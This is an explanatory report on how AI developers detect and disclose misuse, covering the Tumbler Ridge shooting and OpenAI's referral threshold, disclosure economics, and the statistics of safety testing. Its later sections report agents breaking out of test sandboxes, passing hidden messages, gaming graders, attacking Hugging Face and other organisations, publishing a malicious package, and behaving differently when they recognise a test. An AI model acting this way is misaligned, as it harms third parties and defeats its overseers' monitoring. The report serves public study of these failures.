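Developers share information about misuse in several ways. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about fake posts in Kenya was private and specific. Published reports reach everyone, including developers the company has no contact with, but also the attackers. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (2026) says that Anthropic's September report includes pieces of malicious code and prompts. The report also names the malware and some of the groups' web addresses. Security teams can search their own networks for these. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell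 how often members warn each other or what the recipients do with the warnings.

Companies have reasons to share less about misuse than would be useful. The company that investigates pays for the work, while its competitors get much of the benefit. A warning about a jailbreak may reveal a weakness in the sender's product. Lawyers worry about antitrust law when competitors exchange information about customers, and privacy law may limit what a company can share about someone who has not been convicted of a crime.

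Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one developer wrongly bans a novelist for writing about a massacre and the others copy the ban, the novelist loses access to most of the best models at once and may never learn why. A developer that receives a name would do better to investigate before deciding on a ban, though this takes more work.

### What misuse reports leave out

The public learns about misuse mainly through misuse reports, which companies don't have to publish. Anthropic says it believes it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". The reports often describe the attackers in detail and include some things that a purely self-serving company would have left out. Anthropic says, for example, that it can no longer offer the assurance it gave about its older models, which was that they fell well short of helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

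The company still chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic prefers unusual ones, which is sensible for readers who track hackers but tells others little about the everyday fraud that probably affects far more people. The choice can also flatter the company. A report full of spies and missile builders shows that Anthropic is vigilant and that its product is powerful, and Anthropic published this one while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this shows that the cases are exaggerated, but readers cannot compare them with the cases Anthropic did not publish.

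Totals are harder to find than accounts of individual cases. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard interviewed in CIVICUS's *AI Governance* (2026), pointed out that we can learn little from this number about how many credible threats the company missed, how many users it wrongly flagged, or what happened after the referrals. The company is probably referring too few cases if 150 of the 200 led police to a real danger, and it may be referring too many if only two did.

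Companies report delays for some cases but not others, although delays matter to victims and regulators. Failures to detect misuse are the hardest omission to judge, because a company can't report misuse it never noticed. Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation. This could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models work, or that the people who got past them also escaped notice. Separate evidence of how well the company detects misuse of those models, such as results from planted test cases, would help show which is true.

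Reports can also be vague about who was told and when. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which could describe a same-day call to the police or a summary sent to a trade body months later.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-documented dispute about a company's silence concerns killings in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

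Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits. Staff then reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company banned the account but did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

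The plaintiffs give a different account of that decision. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes the first seven American lawsuits, filed in April, which allege that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that management chose to close the account instead. Thirty more suits followed on 2 September. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian* that these suits allege OpenAI's investigators had found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The plaintiffs say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

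One complaint alleges Lehane's involvement "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the claim that Lehane was involved in the referral decision was "absolutely false". He said the investigators report to him and public relations played no part. Kwon's denial, as Bond quoted it, is less specific about whether the investigators recommended a referral. That matters more for judging the decision than who turned the referral down.

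The threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent. An imminence test suits someone who is about to leave the house with a gun. It works badly for someone who is serious but has set no date, even though that person may be easier to stop because the police have time to ask questions and look for weapons. The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

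The ban achieved little because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning users missed. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. By closing the first account without telling anyone outside the company, OpenAI had lost sight of a user it considered dangerous enough to ban, and nobody else had reason to watch her.

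The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI approached the police after the killings and acknowledged that it had considered alerting them earlier. Even then, it needed help from British Columbia officials to reach the RCMP, according to CIVICUS. The plaintiffs contrast this delay with OpenAI's response to a threat against its own staff, when it closed off its offices and alerted the police in San Francisco. Machado noted that the circumstances differed but thought the contrast raised questions about consistency.

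### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June if the new criteria had applied then. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

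O'Leary said OpenAI worked on the criteria "several months ago", so it may have changed them before the shooting. If it did, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned and might have found this one in time. Global News asked the company exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer.

Solomon then asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons in the*). The minister said the company had agreed, but when BetaKit asked, OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting and pressure over Tumbler*). These statements therefore don't show whether the review took place. OpenAI has also promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

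Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. OpenAI's changes seem substantial, and with more than 200 referrals in one quarter, the company now seems to contact police fairly often. But it described the changes to the Canadian government only after eight deaths and under threat of legislation, and it can reverse them without anyone's permission.

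### The lawsuits and the chat logs

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI on 9 March. OpenAI faces 38 suits in US federal court: seven filed in April, thirty filed in September, and one from the government of British Columbia, which Moon (2026) reported on 22 September in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The main claim is negligence. The plaintiffs in the April suits also claim that ChatGPT is a defective product that reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts when it should have challenged them.

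British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits because it walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argues that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases involve the province's laws on policing, mental health and firearms, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

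The company also tried to keep the shooter's conversations secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered them to be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. The judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, companies will find it harder to cite that law as a reason for silence.

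Much of what the public knows about the conversations came from journalists. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and had praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. British Columbia's government obtained the logs only by suing, after OpenAI refused to share them. OpenAI gave them to the RCMP in response to a legal request.

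### The danger of reporting too much

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, thinks governments are drawing the wrong lesson from the case. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) accepts that, in hindsight, a referral would have been better than a ban alone. But he argues that a lower threshold for reporting would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and would expose innocent people to police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that a reporting duty would stop at chatbots. Technology companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents, so the same reasoning could extend to almost everything anyone writes.

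The downsides of a lower threshold can grow steeply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of the users a company flags for violent content in a year will later attack someone, and that its reviewers rank accounts by how dangerous they look.

| Accounts referred to police | Future attackers among them | Other people referred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 5 | 195 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 993 |
| 5,000 | 9 | 4,991 |

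Increasing referrals from 200 to 1,000 finds two more attackers, but it also refers 798 more people to the police who would have harmed nobody, or about 400 for each attacker. Increasing them again to 5,000 finds another two, with about 2,000 such people referred for each. Whether this is worth it depends largely on what the police do. A discreet check of firearms records does much less harm than sending armed officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis.

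Some of these people will be novelists, and others will be describing a fear. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Machado cited studies in which some hate speech detectors disproportionately flagged African American English as offensive, and recommended testing threat detectors for similar bias. He would require a clear legal threshold, human review, trained threat assessors for ambiguous cases and a remedy for people whom a company wrongly reports.

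People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them, including some whom a calm answer would have helped. Therapy provides some evidence of this. Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared American states that adopted *Tarasoff*-style duties to warn at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The study shows that a duty meant to prevent violence could increase it, though chatbots are not therapists and one statistical study can't settle the matter.

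Geist's concern about surveillance is weaker for a case like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations and banned the user. The privacy loss from the reading had occurred, and staff still had to decide whether to pass on a file that worried them. Geist's proposal would help with that decision. He wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to police each year, and governments to set uniform standards if the companies' own are too strict. If OpenAI had published its standards, people could have criticised its imminence test before the shooting.

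Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants to go further and require companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University School of Law worries that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. He sees the lawsuits as an attempt to regulate speech.

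### When silence gives a company away

Economists have studied a simpler version of the company's choice. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed why silence can be self-defeating.

Suppose that each company has a safety record between 0 (terrible) and 1 (perfect), with records spread evenly over the range. Everyone knows that each company knows its own record. A company can publish its record at no cost, and outsiders can verify it. If all companies stay silent, outsiders value each at the average, 0.5, so every company above 0.5 gains by publishing. The companies still silent now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 0.125, and the process continues until every company except the very worst has disclosed. No law is needed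 to make companies disclose, because outsiders assume the worst of any that stay silent.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye instead assumed that a company finds out its record only with probability *p*, and that a company that has found nothing can't prove it. Silence then has a possible innocent explanation, so companies that stay silent about bad records can't be told apart from those that know nothing.

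Let *t* be the record at which an informed company does equally well by publishing or staying silent. Companies above *t* publish. The silent ones consist of a share 1 − *p* of all companies, which found nothing and have an average record of 1/2, and a share *pt*, which found a record below *t* and average *t*/2. Outsiders value a silent company at the average of this mixture:

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

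At the threshold this value must equal *t*. Rearranging gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is *t* = *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*.

| Chance of finding the record (*p*) | Informed companies stay silent below (*t*) | Share of all companies silent | Share of all companies hiding a bad record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 21% |
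| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 9% |

As detection improves, the threshold falls and a silent company is more likely to be hiding something. Fewer than a third of silent companies are hiding something at *p* = 0.5, compared with nine in ten at *p* = 0.99. But the share of all companies hiding a bad record rises at first, from 21% to 25%, because more of them have found something to hide. Concealment becomes rare only when detection is very good.

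The result for *p* close to zero fits the months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Nobody outside OpenAI had reason to think it had records on this person, so its silence raised no suspicion. After her name became public, the police could have asked every large AI company for its records. OpenAI came forward, as the model predicts, but conscience or legal advice would explain that equally well.

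### Where AI departs from the model

Disclosing misuse usually has drawbacks. It can help plaintiffs, alert suspects, teach copycats and upset customers who thought their chats were private. Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed that a cost of disclosure is enough to keep some companies silent, even if everyone knows that they have the information. In the example above, suppose that publishing costs a company 0.1. A company with a record of 0.2 would be left with 0.1 after publishing, which is also the average value of the silent companies, whose records are spread between 0 and 0.2. Companies with records below 0.2, the worst fifth, therefore stay silent.

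A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check a misuse report against the company's logs, so a company can publish a report and still leave out the worst cases. The published figures are also hard to interpret, since a high count may reflect better detection. If readers treat a higher count as a worse record, honest reporting hurts the more diligent company, and the companies with the best records no longer have a reason to disclose first.

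The model also depends on outsiders drawing the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments. Participants were not suspicious enough of people who withheld information, and those with bad news took advantage by withholding it. The public probably knows less about what an AI company is likely to have found than the participants knew about their simple game.

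### When a duty to report discourages looking

A law could require companies to disclose what they find, but this would change their incentive to look. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) and, with A. Mitchell Polinsky, in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

Suppose a company does not yet know its record, and outsiders value the company at 0.5 while it is silent. If disclosure is voluntary and the company looks, half the time it finds a record above 0.5, averaging 0.75, and gains 0.25 on average by publishing. Otherwise it stays silent and loses nothing. Its expected gain is 0.125, so it will look if looking costs less than that. If disclosure is mandatory, it still gains 0.25 on average when the record is above 0.5, but it loses 0.25 on average when the record is below 0.5. The expected gain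 is zero, so any cost is a reason not to look.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that mandatory disclosure is better when companies already have the information, but that voluntary disclosure leads them to acquire more. Either effect can be larger. The two rules are equivalent under strict liability, where a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless, because customers who will be fully compensated don't mind the risk. That solution is harder to apply to misuse, because the victims often have no dealings with the company and no payment fully compensates for a death.

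Under US law, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and faces fines if it knowingly and wilfully fails to. But the statute explicitly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material. One reason is that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If the law ordered a company to search, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence from a trial.

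For 2023 the centre recorded more than 30 million reports from Meta's services, about 1.5 million from Google and 267 from Apple. Apple's services differ from Meta's, but a difference in the amount of abuse is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. The law did not require Apple to scan photos uploaded to its cloud storage, and the company had dropped a plan to do so after privacy advocates criticised it.

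Meta's figure also shows that a duty to report does not necessarily stop a company from looking. Public revulsion at the material is strong, and software can easily recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) describes the company's work with the centre and law enforcement to improve detection and reporting.

Conversations about violence are harder to handle. Fingerprint matching can't distinguish a plan from a short story, so someone has to read and judge, and each judgement creates a record that a plaintiff can later use. A duty that applied only to what employees know would give companies a reason to let software close suspicious accounts without human review. Negligence suits may have a similar effect. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely heavily on the allegation that OpenAI's own investigators read the conversations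 and recommended calling the police. If a classifier had closed the account without human review, the families could still have sued OpenAI for not looking, but they would have had no such recommendation to cite.

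## Why safeguards depend on predictable model behaviour

Detection and disclosure begin only after misuse has started. To prevent misuse, a developer has to act earlier, based on a prediction of how its model will behave. The developer tests the model, sets safeguards to match the results, and publishes claims about both that customers and governments rely on. If the model behaves differently in use, the test results no longer describe it, the safeguards may cover the wrong risks, and the claims are untrue, even though the developer made them in good faith.

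Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses 99.9% of chat requests for code to break into computer systems. It decides to rely on refusals to prevent hacking and saves its more expensive filters for biology. Later it sells the same model as an agent, software that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An extortionist gives the agent a long maintenance job in which the break-in is step 40, and nothing in the wording resembles the requests the model refused in chat. The 99.9% figure was accurate for chat, but the developer had not measured how often the agent refuses. Test results can also stop holding when a task runs far longer than the tests did, or when a model recognises a test and behaves differently.

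### Capabilities, refusals and actions

A developer needs to predict what a model can do, what it will refuse to do and what it will do without being asked. The developer can predict one of these correctly and still be wrong about the others.

Capability is what a model can do if it tries. Developers usually measure it with some safeguards off, since a refusal would hide the ability. A model that breaks into a test server can break into similar servers, but a model that fails may just have had poor tools or too little time. Frontier safety frameworks tie their thresholds to capability, so an underestimate leaves a model with weaker safeguards than the company's policy requires.

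Someone who wants a model's help to cause harm can reword the request and try many times, so the model's average refusal rate matters less than how it responds to the most effective wording that person can find.

Autonomous actions are unrequested steps that a model takes while doing another task. Anthropic (2026), which ran simulations with models from six developers, makes a similar distinction between harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which the model acts on motives of its own. Such actions are especially hard to test for because testers have no list of forbidden requests to try and must guess which situations will cause the model to misbehave.

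### What 10,000 clean tests prove

If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests of a safeguard and sees no failures, the failure rate *p* could still be above zero. The chance that all 10,000 tests pass is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The usual convention is to take the value of *p* that makes this chance 5% as the upper bound on the failure rate. Setting (1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%. For any large number of tests *n* without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

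| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million similar requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | about 1 |

The true number may be much lower, since the tests only rule out numbers above the bound. Whether 3,000 failures would be acceptable depends on the harm they could cause. An extra 3,000 phishing emails would add little to the number criminals already send, but even a handful of complete answers about growing a pathogen could be too many.

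The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A developer might write 100 harmful requests and have a model reword each 100 times. If the rewordings of a request tend to pass or fail together, the developer has closer to 100 independent tests than 10,000, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

A larger problem is that the tests have to resemble real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind that no tester thought of, and the model fails on 10% of those, there will be 10,000 failures in 10 million requests, over three times what the bound allowed. Running more tests of the old kind would not reveal these failures.

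A small risk at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent has a 0.03% chance of doing something harmful at each step, independently of the others, a task of 2,000 steps has a 45% chance of including at least one harmful act. Similarly, if a safeguard fails 0.03% of the time, an attacker who used a script to make 10,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they need fewer attempts.

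### A weakness that earlier tests missed

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a difference between settings much like the one in the chat-and-agent example. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quotes the company's sabotage report, which assessed the risk of its models acting destructively. In new evaluations, both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in certain settings where the model operates a computer. In some cases the models knowingly gave small amounts of help to chemical weapons efforts.

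Anthropic had been selling Opus 4.5 since November 2025, so customers were using the model before these evaluations existed. The company deserves credit for building new tests and publishing an unwelcome result, but that result means the earlier tests had given an incomplete picture of how well the model resisted misuse. The help was small, and the report rated the overall risk from the models' own destructive actions as low but not negligible. According to Axios, much of the confidence in that rating came from Opus 4.6's resemblance to earlier models that many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. That argument is reasonable as long as each model resembles the last.

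A published claim can also be wrong because the company overlooked a place where a safeguard was missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the filters were missing on platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in its first risk report, in February, when it rated the risk from its models very low. It has since corrected that rating to low. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

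### Training for the test

Developers train models to make their behaviour more predictable, but this training can also make the tests less informative. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what users want, but anything that satisfies the grader earns the same reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether a model does what it believes its grader wants or what it believes its users or developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that the two differed. Later versions followed the grader more often. One run of one model can't show how common this is, and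 safety training might counteract it. But if a released model did behave this way, its test scores would be a poor guide to how it behaves when it sees no sign of a grader.

Some training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on one test with a quite different task, in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas and could misbehave. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who ran only that test would have seen an improvement from both the advice training and the direct training.

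Anthropic faced this kind of choice with Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, and trained two versions. The first was trained partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose the second version and now considers this a mistake. In a later test that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version trained on more of the omitted kind of task averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

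### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory, the service that supplies software packages to OpenAI's sealed-off test machines |
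| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI takes it offline |
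| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents find a new route to the internet and a new way to exchange messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
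| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed first and announced the intrusion three days before OpenAI's decisive alert. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). CTech, citing Reuters, reports that the two companies did not communicate about the intrusion until around 20 July.

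OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it understood what had happened, but it did not notice anything wrong until eight days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on earlier warning signs. The leaders who handled the alert of 5 July did not know about the message board or its significance, although another team had seen agents using one in late May.

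The behaviour had understandable causes. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the break-in were among those 198. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking because they had read online that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not, so breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

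When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe test infrastructure had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. A forecast might have been possible from those records. But OpenAI found the pattern using monitors it had improved with hindsight from the investigation, and these results don't show that the same monitors would have raised the alarm in May.

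### Claude models in three organisations' systems

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the longer assessment the company published in September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system during a test |
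| April | The earliest of three further incidents, which involve other Claude models |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing transcripts and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies the three later incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies the three affected organisations, two of which it manages to reach |
| 30 July | It publishes an account of the three |
| August | It finds the January incident among transcripts that its first search missed |
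| 9 September | It publishes the January incident and a revised explanation |

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and without OpenAI's announcement the incidents might have stayed undiscovered for longer. The earliest of the three was discovered about three months after it happened, and the January incident, which was not one of the three, after about seven. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and the January incident shows why that was a sensible question. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

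Each test asked a model to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected. Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and apparently deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

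In July Anthropic explained this mainly as an operational failure, since the models had "believed" that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly labelled what it saw as real at only about 1% of its steps. Researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI attack and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet completely stopped the original plan.

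Instructions also became less effective over time. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. The original run had 1,881 actions. A short test with the rules near the end of the prompt would have greatly overstated how well the model follows them.

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve within its scope and contained signs of both simulation and reality. Running a large number of tests would not necessarily have revealed the problem. The three incidents found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have included none of the six about 65% of the time.

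Such failures were common under other conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). The 141,006 runs covered many other tasks, so the two rates measure different things. But a customer who knew only the lower rate would have been badly prepared for the institute's exercise.

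### Recognising a test

Testers often worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. The models tested are now old, and there is no reason to expect newer ones to do worse.

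Recognising a test also affects how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model acted covertly less often when its written reasoning mentioned a test, and more often when the researchers removed this awareness. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

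Mythos 5 had the opposite problem of treating the real internet as a test, and it behaved worse because of it. Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incident and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Sometimes Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors.

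These rates are hard to interpret, since the models were right that the situation was fake. Anthropic's automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably pushed the figures up. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use. The company also tried a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried it out. A variant deliberately trained to cheat for rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The margin of error on that figure is consistent with a sample of about 50 runs. If the production models had the same number of runs, their true failure rate could still be up to about 6%.

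### Twenty visa applications

Much of a modern model's training takes place on imitation websites. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour, such as submitting invented personal details on application forms, by reasoning correctly that the site or application was fake.

Claude models also submitted forms on real sites in 2026. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model under test sent the US State Department one visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on its website. The department processed none of them. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, attributes the submissions to practice environments that failed to load. That explanation is plausible, though nobody has established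 a link to the habits Anthropic saw in training.

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, roughly four months after the first form and some weeks after the last. It told the State Department on 8 October, at least eight days after the discovery, and published a report the next day. In July, it had taken three days to notify victims. No general US law required it to tell the public in either case (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

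Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), does not name the agencies and gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also covers models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got around a fee or access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic calls the impact minimal and considers the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. That seems fair for the visa forms, but less so for the false tip about a homicide that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, another case Curi and colleagues mention. Anthropic afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

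### What the incidents mean for misuse

None of this was misuse, but it is useful evidence about detection because the developers had advantages they lack with customers. They ran the tests themselves or through a partner, could read full transcripts without invading anybody's privacy, and faced no human adversary who opened new accounts or used stolen keys. They still took between eight days and about seven months to discover what had happened. An intruder among a developer's customers would presumably be harder to find. But the companies may have watched their tests less closely than their products, in which case the comparison is too pessimistic.

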